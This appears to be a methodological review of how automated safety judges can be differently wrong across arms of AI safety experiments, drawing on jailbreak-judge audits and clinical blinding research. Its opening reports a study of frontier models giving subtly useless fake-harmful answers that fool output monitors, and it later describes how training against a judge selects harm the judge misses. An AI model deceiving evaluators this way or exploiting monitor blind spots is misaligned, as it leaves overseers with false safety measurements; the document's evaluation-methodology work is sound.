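The clearest example is a model that only pretends to help. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2026) reports that some leading models respond to harmful requests with answers that sound dangerous but contain subtle errors or are otherwise useless. These answers fooled every output-only monitor the researchers tested, and more capable models were better at producing them. Linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, reliably detected the behaviour, and the researchers checked the probes on data where the truth was verifiable.

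Take the judge from the running example, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and a baseline where 40% of answers are harmful. Suppose the method replaces three quarters of the harmful answers with convincing fakes, which are harmless but which the judge flags 90% of the time, as it does real harm. True harm falls from 40% to 10%, but the judge flags 39% of the answers in both arms, so the experiment shows no effect. The judge's specificity under treatment has dropped to 67%, because a third of the harmless answers there are fakes and the judge flags most of them.

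Panfilov and colleagues found that models' tendency to give fake answers to harmful requests varied unpredictably, even within a single model family. A researcher therefore can't assume that fakes are equally common in two arms just because both started from the same model. An audit might not reveal the difference, because an annotator without training in chemistry may mistake a fake synthesis for a real one and repeat the judge's error in the reference label. The auditors also have to decide what "harmful" means. The judge is wrong to flag a fake if the experiment measures whether a user could do damage with the answer, but right if it measures whether the model appears willing to help.

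Some defences disrupt the model once it starts on a harmful answer, so that its output degenerates into nonsense. This output is neither a refusal nor useful to an attacker, and judges classify it differently. In Bin Safi's set of 100 answers to encoded or obfuscated prompts, graders counted between 49 and 100 as non-refusals. She attributes the spread to a rubric that had no clear place for garbled decodings. The reference judge counted 99 as non-refusals but none as compliance. Researchers who score every non-refusal as harmful would therefore count a defence's garbled output against it, an error they could avoid by counting only compliance.

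A model that is asked for ways to steal card data may instead explain how to protect it. In the same study, one grader's non-refusal rate rose by 8.9 points when such answers were ruled to be evasions instead of refusals, although the answers hadn't changed. A safety method that teaches a model to redirect people in this way would produce many more of these answers, and any judge that checks for refusals instead of harm would penalise the method for them.

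### A different mix of cases

A judge's error rates can differ between the arms even if it treats every kind of answer identically in both, because the mix of harmful answers can differ. Suppose the judge catches 98% of obvious harm and 60% of subtle harm. If 80% of the harmful answers in one arm are obvious, its sensitivity there is 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.904. If only 40% are obvious in the other arm, its sensitivity there is 0.4 × 0.98 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.752.

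A method could easily cause that shift by removing the harm easiest to recognise. In the table below, each arm has 1,000 answers, and the method cuts obvious harm by five sixths but does not reduce subtle harm.

| | Baseline | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously harmful answers | 240 | 40 |
| Subtly harmful answers | 60 | 60 |
| Expected number caught | 271.2 | 75.2 |
| Overall sensitivity | 90.4% | 75.2% |

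Ignoring false positives, the true effect is −20 points and the measured effect is −19.6. The estimate is nearly right because the method changed only the kind of harm that the judge catches well. The measured relative reduction is too large, at 72% instead of 67%, and the judge misses a quarter of the remaining harm.

A method that made obvious harm subtle without removing any of it would be worse. If 30% of answers were harmful in both arms, but the split between obvious and subtle harm was 80/20 in the baseline arm and 40/60 in the treatment arm, the judge would flag 27.1% of baseline answers and 22.6% of treatment answers. The method would appear to reduce harm by 4.6 percentage points even though it prevented none.

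Doctors call this problem spectrum bias, or spectrum effects. A diagnostic test's sensitivity depends on the mix of cases among the sick, because advanced disease tends to be easier to detect, and its specificity depends on the mix among the healthy. The urine dipstick test for infection is a standard example. Studies that compare very ill patients with very healthy volunteers tend to overstate a test's accuracy because they leave out the difficult cases in between. For the same reason, a judge validated on blatant harm and flat refusals will look more accurate than it is.

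A safety method can also change the judge's specificity by changing the mix of harmless answers. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 1% of flat refusals but 15% of careful answers that discuss a dangerous topic safely. If 90% of the harmless answers are refusals and the rest are careful answers, specificity is 97.6%. If a method teaches the model to answer carefully where it used to refuse, and the split becomes half and half, specificity drops to 92%. A method that makes the model refuse would therefore look safer than one that makes it answer safely, even if both prevented the same amount of harm.

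Medical researchers have also found that a test's accuracy can vary with how common the disease is. Similarly, a human annotator who has just read fifty refusals in a row can tell that harm is rare in that arm, and may begin to see harm in milder answers or stop looking for it. A judge that sees only one answer at a time has no information about how common harm is in the arm.

The choice of outputs to audit can also make a judge's error rate appear to differ between arms. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) compared four judges with human labels, separately for models with and without defences. The HarmBench classifier agreed with the humans on 90% of the defended outputs and 82% of the undefended ones, and the other three judges also did better on defended outputs. But the undefended sample seems to include four experiments that the researchers picked because the automated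 labels looked questionable, so harder cases could explain the whole gap, even if defences don't make outputs easier to judge. Accuracy figures also don't show whether the rate of false positives or false negatives changed.

### Choosing answers by the judge's score

Some safety methods use a judge, for example to pick the answer with the best safety score from several, or to train the model to raise that score. If the same judge then scores the experiment, its sensitivity in the treatment arm can fall sharply.

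Suppose a model gives a harmful answer 40% of the time, and a safety method draws up to eight answers to each prompt and returns the first one that the judge from the running example passes. The judge passes 4 harmful answers for every 57 harmless ones, so about 6.6% of the returned answers are truly harmful. The method's true effect is a drop from 40% to 6.6%, or −33 points.

Nearly every harmful answer that remains in the treatment arm is one the judge has already missed. When the same judge scores that arm, it passes those answers again, so the measured harmful rate is almost zero. The judge's sensitivity falls from 90% in the baseline arm to nearly zero in the treatment arm. The measured effect is −39 points, but it would have been about −28 if the judge's error rates had been the same in both arms.

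This assumes that the judge repeats its mistakes. If its mistakes were independent from one reading to the next, a second reading would catch 90% of the harm that the first missed. The evidence suggests that judges do repeat their mistakes. When Zhou and colleagues graded each altered reply three times and took the majority verdict, GPT-4o-mini's error rate fell only from 19.9% to 18.2%. Llama Guard 4 was even more consistent. In its worst case, its error rate was 12.3% on a single reading, and it judged 11.9% of the replies wrongly all three times.

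Training against a judge has a similar effect, but more gradually. Each round makes the answers that the judge flags rarer. It doesn't penalize the harmful answers that the judge misses, so they make up a growing share of the remaining harm. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone. If the training also rewards helpfulness, harmful answers that the judge misses may be rewarded both for being helpful and for passing the judge, and so become more common. True harm could then rise while measured harm falls. Using a different judge for the final scoring avoids this measurement error to the extent that it doesn't share the first judge's blind spots.

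Attacks can select for judge errors in the opposite direction, toward false positives. Luo and Han count a request as jailbroken if the judge gives a harmful verdict on any attempt within a fixed budget, which ranges from 5 to 80 attempts depending on the type of attack. Each extra attempt is another chance for a false positive. If the judge has a specificity of 99% and its errors are independent, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still have 14% of requests counted as jailbroken after 15 attempts, and 55% after 80.

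Real errors aren't independent, and some harmless outputs are very easy to grade. In the same experiments, one attack scored 0% against two models behind a filter that rejects suspicious prompts, with 15 attempts at each of 100 requests. False positives are more of a worry when the model writes its own harmless answers, which vary from one attempt to the next. If the attacker also stops at the first harmful verdict, the more resistant arm faces more attempts, so the judge has more chances to wrongly flag a harmless answer in that arm. This lowers specificity per request in the treatment arm and makes the method look less safe.

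### When the judge and the model are related

Language-model judges may favour text from their own model or its relatives, a tendency known as self-preference or self-enhancement bias. In many safety experiments both arms use the same underlying model, so any favouritism should largely cancel. The bias matters when the method changes which model the text comes from. For example, one common type of defence has a second model revise the answers, and a developer may train the treated model on answers from a different model family. If the judge is lenient towards its relatives and one of them wrote the treatment answers, the judge's sensitivity falls, its specificity rises, and the method looks safer than it is.

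The size of this effect in safety grading is far from settled. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant used Command R to write longer versions of answers and warned that this might bias Command R as a judge. When they compared near-identical answers, Command R preferred the longer versions by 8 points, while most judges were neutral or preferred the originals. But Llama 3 70B, an unrelated model, showed the same preference, and Command R's larger sibling showed none. In the more realistic test, Command R's preference disappeared.

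The eight graders in Bin Safi's study offer another rough check for favouritism. Qwen3-8B recognised 35% of the compliant answers from a Qwen model and 33% of those from a Gemma model, so it was no more lenient towards its own family. Gemma 2 9B recognised 4% of the Gemma answers and 9% of the Qwen answers, which is consistent with favouritism. But it recognised only 5 and 14 answers respectively, and the Gemma set had more of the historical answers that small graders tend to miss.

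A judge might also be more accurate on text from models in its own family, which would push the estimate the other way. The added passage that most affected GPT-4o-mini misled it on 8% of harmful replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but on 26% of those from Llama 2 and 39% of those from Vicuna, another open model. If shared family explains that pattern, a method that had a GPT model rewrite the answers would raise this judge's sensitivity and look less safe than it is. Zhou and colleagues found no such pattern for Llama Guard 4, whose error rate under the passage that affected it most was 10% to 15% for all four models, including Llama 2. The models also differ in other ways, such as fluency and the kinds of harm they produce, so shared family may not explain GPT-4o-mini's gap.

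## What have human audits of safety judges found?

Human audits have found that a judge's error rates vary with the model, the attack and the subject of the request. Few audits have measured whether these rates also differ between a safety method and its baseline. To do that, an audit must count missed harm and false alarms separately in each arm, but most audits report a single agreement figure for all answers combined.

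### One judge, different answers

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges on 596 answers from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests that comes with its own classifier. Three people had labelled each answer, and Gao took the majority label as the truth. Gao's counts imply that about 45% of the answers were harmful. The last column below follows from that figure and the other two columns.

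| Judge | Sensitivity | Precision | Share of answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 84% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 81% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 94% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 89% | 3% |

These judges rated anywhere from 3% to 53% of the same answers as harmful. The three language-model judges are small and old, and Gao did not tune their prompts, so a current model would probably do much better.

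Gao gives one set of error rates per judge, averaged over many models and attacks, so the table can't show differential error. Gao comes closer in another experiment, which put a refusal sentence in front of harmful answers that each judge had correctly flagged. The HarmBench classifier changed 0.4% of its verdicts, but Phi-3.5-mini changed 39%. If every harmful answer in the treatment arm opened with such a sentence, Phi-3.5-mini's sensitivity there would be about 40% instead of 65%.

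The HarmBench classifier flagged too many answers in Gao's audit but too few in another. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight automated evaluators with human labels on 1,040 answers from two Llama models. The answers were to prompts made with GCG, an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. Humans labelled 48 answers as harmful, and the classifier missed 21 of those. The next table adds the error rates that Eiras and colleagues measured on their answers before any rewriting.

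| Audit of the HarmBench classifier | Answers | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao | 596 | 97% | 84% |
| Eiras and colleagues | 100 | 88% | 78% |
| *What Counts as Attack Success?* | 1,040 | 56% | 99% |

Different labelling rules, or different versions of the classifier, may account for some of the spread. Gao's answers also come from the set that HarmBench's developers built to validate this classifier, which may make it look more accurate than it is. Still, the classifier overcounted harm on Gao's answers and undercounted it on the GCG answers, flagging 3.2% as harmful when 4.6% were. Researchers therefore can't assume that a judge will err in the same direction on different sets of answers, such as those from the two arms of an experiment.

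### Error by model and by attack

The largest audit is *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which measured how judges' accuracy varies between models and between attacks. The researchers sent 100 HarmBench requests to four open models, both plainly and with four kinds of attack. A judge called StrongREJECT scored every output, and people then labelled 6,642 of the outputs it had flagged. The researchers used these labels to test four other judges.

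The paper reports that 78% of the flagged outputs were harmful, but its counts are 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, which means 78% were harmless. It seems to have swapped the two percentages, since it also reports that the lowest harm scores were the most common.

The researchers compared accuracy on a subset of 2,746 outputs, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs for each pairing of model and attack. On plain requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly labeled 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's outputs and 58% of Gemma 27B's. In a balanced set, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so J is twice the accuracy minus 1, or −0.10 for Llama and 0.16 for Gemma. The classifier was close to useless on both models, and the sum of its sensitivity and specificity differed by 26 points between them.

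The accuracies don't show which of the two error rates changed. The 13-point gap is also less certain than it looks, because each pairing had about 137 outputs on average, which gives the gap a standard error of roughly 6 points, and because this example was selected for the paper from many pairings.

These figures don't estimate sensitivity or specificity on ordinary outputs, because people labelled only what StrongREJECT had flagged. That left out nearly all the plain refusals, which are easy to judge, and any harm that StrongREJECT missed. Suppose 900 of 1,000 outputs are plain refusals, and a judge gets all of those right but only half of the other 100. Its accuracy is 95% on the whole set and 50% on the hard cases. The paper's finding that judges do little better than a coin flip applies to the hard cases. The figures are still good evidence that error varies with the model and the attack,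 because the researchers selected the outputs the same way for each.

The audit also found that judge error could change which attack looked strongest. Best-of-N sends up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of a request and counts as successful if the judge flags any output. Against Gemma-3-1B, it had the highest reported success rate of the attacks compared, but it came last when the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision.

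That correction probably lowers Best-of-N's success rate too much. It assumes each successful request has only one flagged output, but a sampling attack can produce several. If precision is 20% and a request has ten flagged outputs, the chance that at least one is truly harmful is 89%, assuming independent errors. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) used a correction that allows for this. The correction lowered the success rate most on a model with a defence called Circuit Breakers. This larger drop may not be due to differential error, because precision also falls when harm is rarer.

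*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) compared two automated evaluators on the same answers, without relying mainly on human labels. The evaluators disagreed on 1.3% of answers in one category of attack and 97% in another. When two yes-or-no verdicts differ, one of them is wrong, so the evaluators' error rates in the second category must add up to at least 97%.

Agreement between judges doesn't guarantee that they are right. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges agreed almost unanimously on several of the harmful requests and were still mostly wrong. Their mistakes overlapped heavily, so a majority vote would not fix them. Three judges were right on 51% to 59% of all outputs, but on only 17% to 30% of the outputs that every other judge got wrong.

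A less selective audit found agreement between judges more informative. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, checked WildGuard and Qwen3Guard on answers that neither judge had filtered. The judges were right 91% to 95% of the time when they agreed, but WildGuard was right only about 40% of the time when they disagreed.

### An audit with registered thresholds

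Chang and colleagues studied whether language models trained identically except for the random seed are vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. They used WildGuard to label each answer as a refusal or not, so their audit measures errors about refusal, not harm. Two authors labelled 1,200 answers from 15 models without knowing which model had written each answer or how WildGuard had labelled it. They settled their disagreements before comparing their labels with WildGuard's.

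They had also preregistered predictions that WildGuard's accuracy would be at least 0.90 and that its kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 being perfect, would be at least 0.8. Accuracy was 0.880 (95% interval 0.853 to 0.905) and kappa was 0.517. They weighted the accuracy to correct for their deliberate oversampling of cases where the two judges disagreed, but they seem not to have weighted the kappa, so it probably understates agreement on ordinary answers.

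The judge did pass a looser rule, which required an accuracy of at least 0.85 overall and 0.75 for every model. This rule was switched from unweighted to weighted accuracy before any labelling began. The change was sensible given the oversampling, but the judge would have failed the unweighted version, because its unweighted accuracy was 0.758 and six of the 15 models fell below 0.75.

On jailbreak prompts, most of WildGuard's errors were false alarms. It caught at least 91% of the non-refusals from each of the 12 models the authors had trained. But only about 60% of the answers it labeled as non-refusals were actually non-refusals. In a study comparing two such models, error could therefore come mainly from a difference in WildGuard's specificity between them.

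Accuracy for individual models ranged from 0.782 to 0.953. The audit did not test for a difference between models and made "no claim either way". This was appropriate, because the interval for the lowest model ran from 0.597 to 0.947, and for each of two models, changing one heavily weighted label would have lowered accuracy below 0.75. Even a large sample can provide little information about each condition when it covers 15 of them. The models were also not arms of a safety experiment, since none had a defence that the others lacked.

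Human labels also reproduced the paper's main result, that two models tend to fail on more similar prompts if they share a pretraining run. The paper measures this effect as the difference in average correlation between pairs that share a run and pairs that do not. On another 1,200 answers, from four models, the difference was 0.156 (0.036 to 0.294) with human labels and 0.203 with WildGuard's, so the judge may have inflated the effect by 30%. This check is more useful than the accuracy figures for finding out whether a conclusion depends on the judge.

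*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports error rates by model and by subject. Its system of three automated evaluators agreed with human labels on 89% of 600 answers from four models, but missed 23.6% of true jailbreaks. The system wrongly flagged 4.6% of harmless answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro and less than 3% from each of the other three models. It missed 33% of jailbreaks about biology and 11.4% of those about hacking.

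The gap between subjects could bias a comparison between arms, just as a changing mix of obvious and subtle harm can. If the answers were split evenly between the two subjects and a safety method removed only the hacking answers, the system's sensitivity would fall from about 78% to 67%.

### Upper bounds that don't bound the effect

Some authors use an audit to argue that judge error can only have made their method look worse. *SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for a defence that pushes an audio-language model's internal activations towards refusal. People labelled 500 answers from five models, with and without the defence, and did not know which were which. The paper reports the results for both arms together.

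| | Judge's verdict: harmful | Judge's verdict: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 183 | 3 |
| Truly harmless | 43 | 271 |

The judge raised 43 false alarms and missed 3 harmful answers. The false alarms had a common pattern in which the model refused, then explained why the request was dangerous or suggested a legal alternative, and the judge flagged the response because of its topic. Lin and colleagues conclude that their reported attack success rates are upper bounds on the true rates and that, if anything, they underestimated their method's benefit.

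The second conclusion doesn't follow from the first. Suppose the judge overstates the harmful rate in both arms, and call the overstatement in each arm its excess. Then

measured effect = true effect + (treatment excess − baseline excess)

Both excesses are positive, but the difference between them can be positive or negative. We can illustrate how much this could matter by assuming that each arm supplied 250 of the 500 answers and ignoring the 3 misses.

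| Where the 43 false alarms fell | Baseline excess | Treatment excess | Error in the measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the baseline | 17.2 points | 0 | −17.2 points (method looks safer than it is) |
| Half in each arm | 8.6 points | 8.6 points | 0 |
| All in the treatment | 0 | 17.2 points | +17.2 points (method looks less safe than it is) |

Lin and colleagues may still be right. If the judge's error rates were the same in both arms, the measured benefit would be smaller than the real one. A defence that produces more refusals might also produce more of the explained refusals that confused the judge. But these are arguments about how the false alarms were divided between the arms, which a pooled table doesn't show.

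The judge's specificity also appears to have varied. Its pooled specificity was 271 out of 314, or 86%, and a judge with that specificity would flag about 14% of answers even if none were harmful. On one set of requests, the judge flagged only 0.6% of a defended model's answers, so its specificity there must have been above 99%. Either the audit sample contained unusually many hard cases, or the judge's error rates vary greatly between sets of requests.

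*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) tested a prompt wrapper designed to reduce unsafe overconfidence in medical chatbots. Two judges, GPT-5.4-nano and Claude Sonnet 5, graded the same 3,534 answers. GPT-5.4-nano called 1,147 answers unsafe that Sonnet 5 did not, while the reverse was true of only 15.

If Sonnet 5 was always right, then GPT-5.4-nano overcounted harm, and its errors were even more one-sided than those of Lin and colleagues' judge. By Lin and colleagues' reasoning, GPT-5.4-nano should then have understated the wrapper's benefit. But on the same 1,200 pairs of answers, it measured a reduction of 24.7 points, while Sonnet 5 measured 13.1, so it would have nearly doubled the benefit instead. Sonnet 5 is not a human reference, so the true reduction could be either figure or some other value.

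*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) compared a judge with two safety experts on 270 answers. The judge missed 26 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 10 harmless ones, so the paper describes its attack success rates as conservative lower bounds.

They report a false negative rate of 9.6% and a false positive rate of 3.7%, but both are shares of all 270 answers. The reported precision of 94.4% implies that about 195 answers were harmful and 75 were harmless. The judge therefore missed about 13% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged about 13% of the harmless ones. It undercounted harm in this sample only because most of the answers were harmful. If 20% of the answers in a defended arm were harmful, the same 13% error rates would give a measured rate of 28%, so the supposed lower bound would be 8 points above the true rate.

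### Audits that look at both arms

Few audits report a judge's errors separately for defended and undefended models. In one that does, by Luo and Han, all four judges agreed with people more often on defended outputs, but the comparison gives only accuracy, not false positive and false negative rates.

A pooled agreement rate can hide a large gap between arms even when the audit samples every arm. For *AttentionSwitch* (2026), which proposes a defence against jailbreaks, people labelled 540 answers, 90 from each of six defence conditions. They agreed with WildGuard on 97.22% and disagreed on 15 answers. If all 15 came from one condition, agreement there would be only 83%, and that condition's measured rate could be off by up to 17 percentage points.

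An error of that size would matter for some of the paper's results but not others. With 30 training examples, the defence raised Llama 3.1's rejection rate for attacks by 12 points, from 87% to just under 100%. For OpenChat-3.5 the gain was 48 points, which is too large for the 15 disagreements to explain, however they were distributed.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared three training arms. Two authors labeled 200 answers without knowing which arm each came from, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with them on 93%. Of its 14 errors, 13 were harmful answers that it had passed. With about 67 answers per arm, those misses could lower the measured rate of harmful answers by as much as 19 points in one arm if they all fell there, or lower it about equally in all three if they were spread evenly.

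*Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) tests how changes to an image affect an attack, and checks whether the judge's error depended on which change was made. One person labelled 250 answers from four conditions, with extra answers near the judge's cut-off, where a small change in score would alter the verdict. The authors then estimated how much each condition's success rate would change if human labels replaced the judge's.

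| Condition | Estimated shift in success rate |
|---|---|
| Baseline | +7.2 points |
| Pad | +1.6 points |
| Distract-random | −3.4 points |
| Distract-relevant | +3.4 points |

The paper describes these shifts as small and reports that none of them reverses a main finding. That is a fair assessment of its own results, but the shifts have different signs, so their sizes add when two conditions with opposite shifts are compared. The difference between the baseline and the distract-random condition changes by 10.6 points, which is more than the improvement from many safety methods. Each condition had only about 60 labels from one annotator, so chance could explain much of this change. The study also varied the attack, not a defence.

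The closest example for a defence is *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), which steers refusal in language models that don't use the standard attention mechanism. Two raters labelled 300 answers sampled from the conditions that mattered for the paper's claims. For Falcon-Mamba under one attack, they found harm in all 20 undefended answers and in none of the 18 defended ones. These samples are small, but they are enough to show an effect this large. Even if the true rates of harm were 83% without the defence and 19% with it, roughly the pessimistic ends of the two 95% intervals, the defence would have cut harm by 64 percentage points.

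The same paper also makes the broader claim, unsupported by its data, that every defence result is conservative. It bases this on 97 answers with stored verdicts, on which its main judge, Llama Guard 3, raised five false alarms and missed nothing. As with Lin and colleagues' audit, whether such errors make the results conservative depends on which arm the false alarms came from.

The judge's 94.8% agreement with human labels on the 97 answers did not reveal a large error in one control condition. When the authors steered a model called RWKV in a random direction, the judge put the attack success rate at 32.3%, but the rate based on human labels was far lower. This error made the authors' result look weaker than it was, because the control was supposed to have little effect. The same overcount in an undefended baseline would have made a defence look better than it was.

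## Can blinding the judge prevent it?

Blinding a judge prevents some differential error, but not most of the kinds that safety methods cause. A blinded judge doesn't know which arm an outcome came from, so that knowledge can't bias the verdict. But the judge can still react to anything the treatment changed in the outcome itself.

### What clinical trials found

The best evidence that knowing the arm can change a result comes from trials in which both blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcome. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, collected 21 such trials, with 4,391 patients. Most of the outcomes called for judgement, such as whether a wound had healed. For each trial, they divided the odds ratio for treatment failure according to the unblinded assessors by that according to the blinded ones. A result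 below 1 means the unblinded assessors saw more benefit.

The average was 0.64 (95% interval 0.43 to 0.96), a large exaggeration. Suppose a safety method cuts harm from 40% to 30%. If the baseline rate stayed at 40% and the odds ratio were multiplied by 0.64, the treatment rate would appear to be 21.5%, a drop of 18.5 percentage points instead of 10.

The unblinded assessors recorded fewer failures than the blinded assessors in both arms, 18% fewer among control patients and 35% fewer among treated patients. This difference between the arms biased the comparison, and in the median trial, reclassifying just 3% of patients would have removed the bias. In an experiment with 200 answers per arm, 3% is 12 verdicts, enough to move the effect by 6 points if they all fell in one arm.

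A larger study later found no average effect. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020; known as MetaBLIND) compared separate trials of similar treatments. For subjective outcomes, it used 397 trials from 46 meta-analyses, and about half of the trials had blinded assessors. The average ratio was 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18). Hróbjartsson was also an author of this study, and the team wrote that the result surprised them.

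Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, pooled earlier studies of both kinds.

| Source | Comparison | Trials | Ratio of odds ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hróbjartsson and colleagues | Within the same trials | 21 | 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96) |
| Moustgaard and colleagues | Between separate trials | 397 | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) |
| Pitre and colleagues | Within the same trials | 83 | 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) |
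| Pitre and colleagues | Between separate trials | 1,579 | 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96) |

The intervals of the two main results overlap between 0.86 and 0.96, so an average exaggeration of 4% to 14% would fit both. Individual trials can have large biases even when the average is near 1. Among the 21 trials, the ratio ranged from 0.02 to 14.4, and Hróbjartsson and colleagues warn against using their average to correct any particular trial.

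Confounding could explain some of the remaining gap, because trials that blind their assessors differ from other trials in many ways. Moustgaard and colleagues suggest that trials run under everyday conditions may be less likely to use blinding and may also show smaller benefits, which would hide any exaggeration from the lack of blinding. But they expected most confounding to make the lack of blinding look worse, and adjusting for several trial features, one at a time, changed little. The within-trial studies avoid this problem, but few trials use two sets of assessors, and those that do may be the ones where researchers already suspected bias.

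The within-trial evidence is more convincing about whether knowing the arm can change verdicts, because both sets of assessors saw largely the same patients. But MetaBLIND is a good reason to doubt that the typical bias is as large as 36%.

### Cochrane's questions, rewritten for a judge

Reviewers of medical trials use the RoB 2 tool to rate the risk of bias in a result. Its fourth domain covers how the trial measured the outcome. The table paraphrases that domain's five questions from Cochrane's *RoB 2.0 guidance 2019* (2019) and adapts each one to an automated judge.

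| | In a clinical trial | In a safety experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | Was the method of measurement inappropriate? | Is the judge known to be poor at recognising this kind of harm? |
| 4.2 | Could measurement have differed between the groups? | Did the judge's version, prompt, threshold or length limit differ between the arms? |
| 4.3 | Did the assessors know who received the treatment? | Could the judge tell which arm an answer came from? |
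| 4.4 | Could that knowledge have influenced the assessment? | Does the label require judgement, or does a fixed rule settle it? |
| 4.5 | Is it likely that it did? | Do verdicts change when researchers add or swap arm labels? |

A "yes" or "probably yes" to 4.1 or 4.2 means a high risk of bias. If both answers are "no" and the assessors did not know which arm they were assessing, the risk is low. If they did know, the risk is low when that knowledge could not have influenced their assessment, "some concerns" when it could have but probably did not, and high when it probably did. Missing information about 4.2 rules out a low rating.

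Cochrane lists both death and the result of an automated test as outcomes that involve no judgement. Applying this literally to a language-model judge could be a mistake. The judge is automated, but deciding whether an answer is harmful takes judgement, much as reading an X-ray does.

The rules also treat successful blinding as enough to make the risk of differential error low. Kahan, Feagan and Jairath (2017), in *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials*, likewise assume that error rates will typically be equal across arms when assessors are blinded. That assumption is reasonable for a drug that leaves no visible trace, but a safety method often changes the text the judge reads. A version for AI experiments therefore needs a sixth question, which asks whether the style of the answers could affect the verdict even if the judge doesn't know which arm an answer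 came from. If it could, blinding alone shouldn't be enough for a low rating.

### Hiding the arm

Researchers can remove most of the cues outside the answer with a short script.

| Cue | How it reveals the arm | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | It may contain the safety instruction under test | Strip it, and show the judge only the user's request and the final answer |
| File names | A name may include "defended" or "baseline" | Replace names with random codes and store the key separately |
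| Visible reasoning | The treated model may cite a safety policy before it answers | Strip it from both arms, and score it separately if it could itself be harmful |
| Fixed refusal phrases | A filter may return the same sentence every time | If the phrase is the whole answer, label it by one rule in both arms; otherwise keep it and test its effect |
| Presentation order | The treated answer may always come second in a pair | Randomise the order, or score each pair both ways |
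| Batching by condition | One judge prompt may contain twenty answers from the same arm | Score each answer in a fresh context, or mix the arms at random |

Any stripping must follow the same rule in both arms, or it will create a new difference between them. When a defence also rewords the user's request before the model reads it, the judge should see the original in both arms.

Researchers should score all the arms together, with one fixed version of the judge and one prompt. Reusing old baseline verdicts is risky even if the judge never sees an arm label. Suppose 40% of the answers in each arm are harmful, and an update raised the judge's sensitivity from 80% to 90% after it scored the baseline. If its specificity stayed at 95%, the measured harm rate would be 35% in the baseline arm and 39% in the treatment arm, so a treatment with no effect would appear to increase harm by 4 percentage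 points.

The clinical studies tested human judges, who may hope that a treatment works, so they don't show whether a language-model judge reacts to an arm label. Researchers can easily test this by repeating the within-trial comparison on their own judge, scoring the same answers with no label, with the true label and with the labels swapped. If the estimated effect changes by more than it does between repeated runs of the same prompt, the judge is reacting to the label.

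The main analysis should still use the blinded scores. Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against blinding only a subsample to justify unblinded scores, because such checks are too small to detect the bias. An automated judge can score everything blind at no extra cost.

### When the answer gives the arm away

Medical outcomes can also reveal the treatment. Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded trials in which assessors had clearly become unblinded, for example because an X-ray showed ceramic material from the experimental treatment. The BCG vaccine against tuberculosis usually leaves a scar, and Cochrane notes that doctors may be less likely to order an X-ray for someone with the scar. That should make the vaccine look more protective than it is. However, a review found lower estimated protection in the trials at higher risk of this bias, so the error may not run in the direction that a plausible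 mechanism suggests.

A safety method can change almost every answer in ways that reveal its arm. One way to measure this is to ask a model to guess which arm each answer came from. Accuracy near 50% would be reassuring, but higher accuracy is hard to interpret because a method that works also makes the arms distinguishable. If the method cuts the rate of harmful answers from 40% to 5%, a model that guessed "baseline" for every harmful answer and "treatment" for every harmless one would be right 67.5% of the time. It is more informative to test the guesses separately on answers with a reference label of harmful and answers with a reference label of harmless.

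Even a judge that never guesses the arm can respond to style. Having another model rewrite every answer into a common style before the judge sees it is therefore a stronger remedy than hiding labels. This can remove apologies, formatting and stock warnings. Eiras and colleagues found that several judges missed more harm when answers were written as stories, while bulleted lists made little difference, so a plain list of the answer's claims and instructions is a better format than a narrative.

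Rewriting can also change the harm the experiment measures. The rewriting model may refuse to reproduce dangerous instructions or leave out a crucial step. It may also correct the errors in a deliberately useless answer and make it dangerous. If any of these happens more often in one arm, rewriting replaces one differential error with another.

To check whether rewriting changes the labels, researchers can take answers from each arm that have reference labels of harmful or harmless, rewrite them, and have annotators label the new versions without seeing the old labels. For each arm, they then count how many labels changed from harmful to harmless and how many changed from harmless to harmful. The annotators should also relabel some answers in their original wording, because people don't always agree with earlier labels even when the text is the same.

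A small check can miss a sizeable error. If none of 50 harmful answers in an arm became harmless, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. If 40% of that arm's answers were harmful, losing 6% of them would lower its true harm rate by 2.4 points. When the check fails or is too small to be useful, scoring the original answers and instructing the judge to ignore tone is safer. That instruction greatly reduced one judge's errors in tests by Zhou and colleagues.

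### Blinding the auditors

Human auditors need blinding as much as the judge does, because their labels are the standard for measuring its errors. If the auditors favour one arm, an audit can find differential error in a judge that has none.

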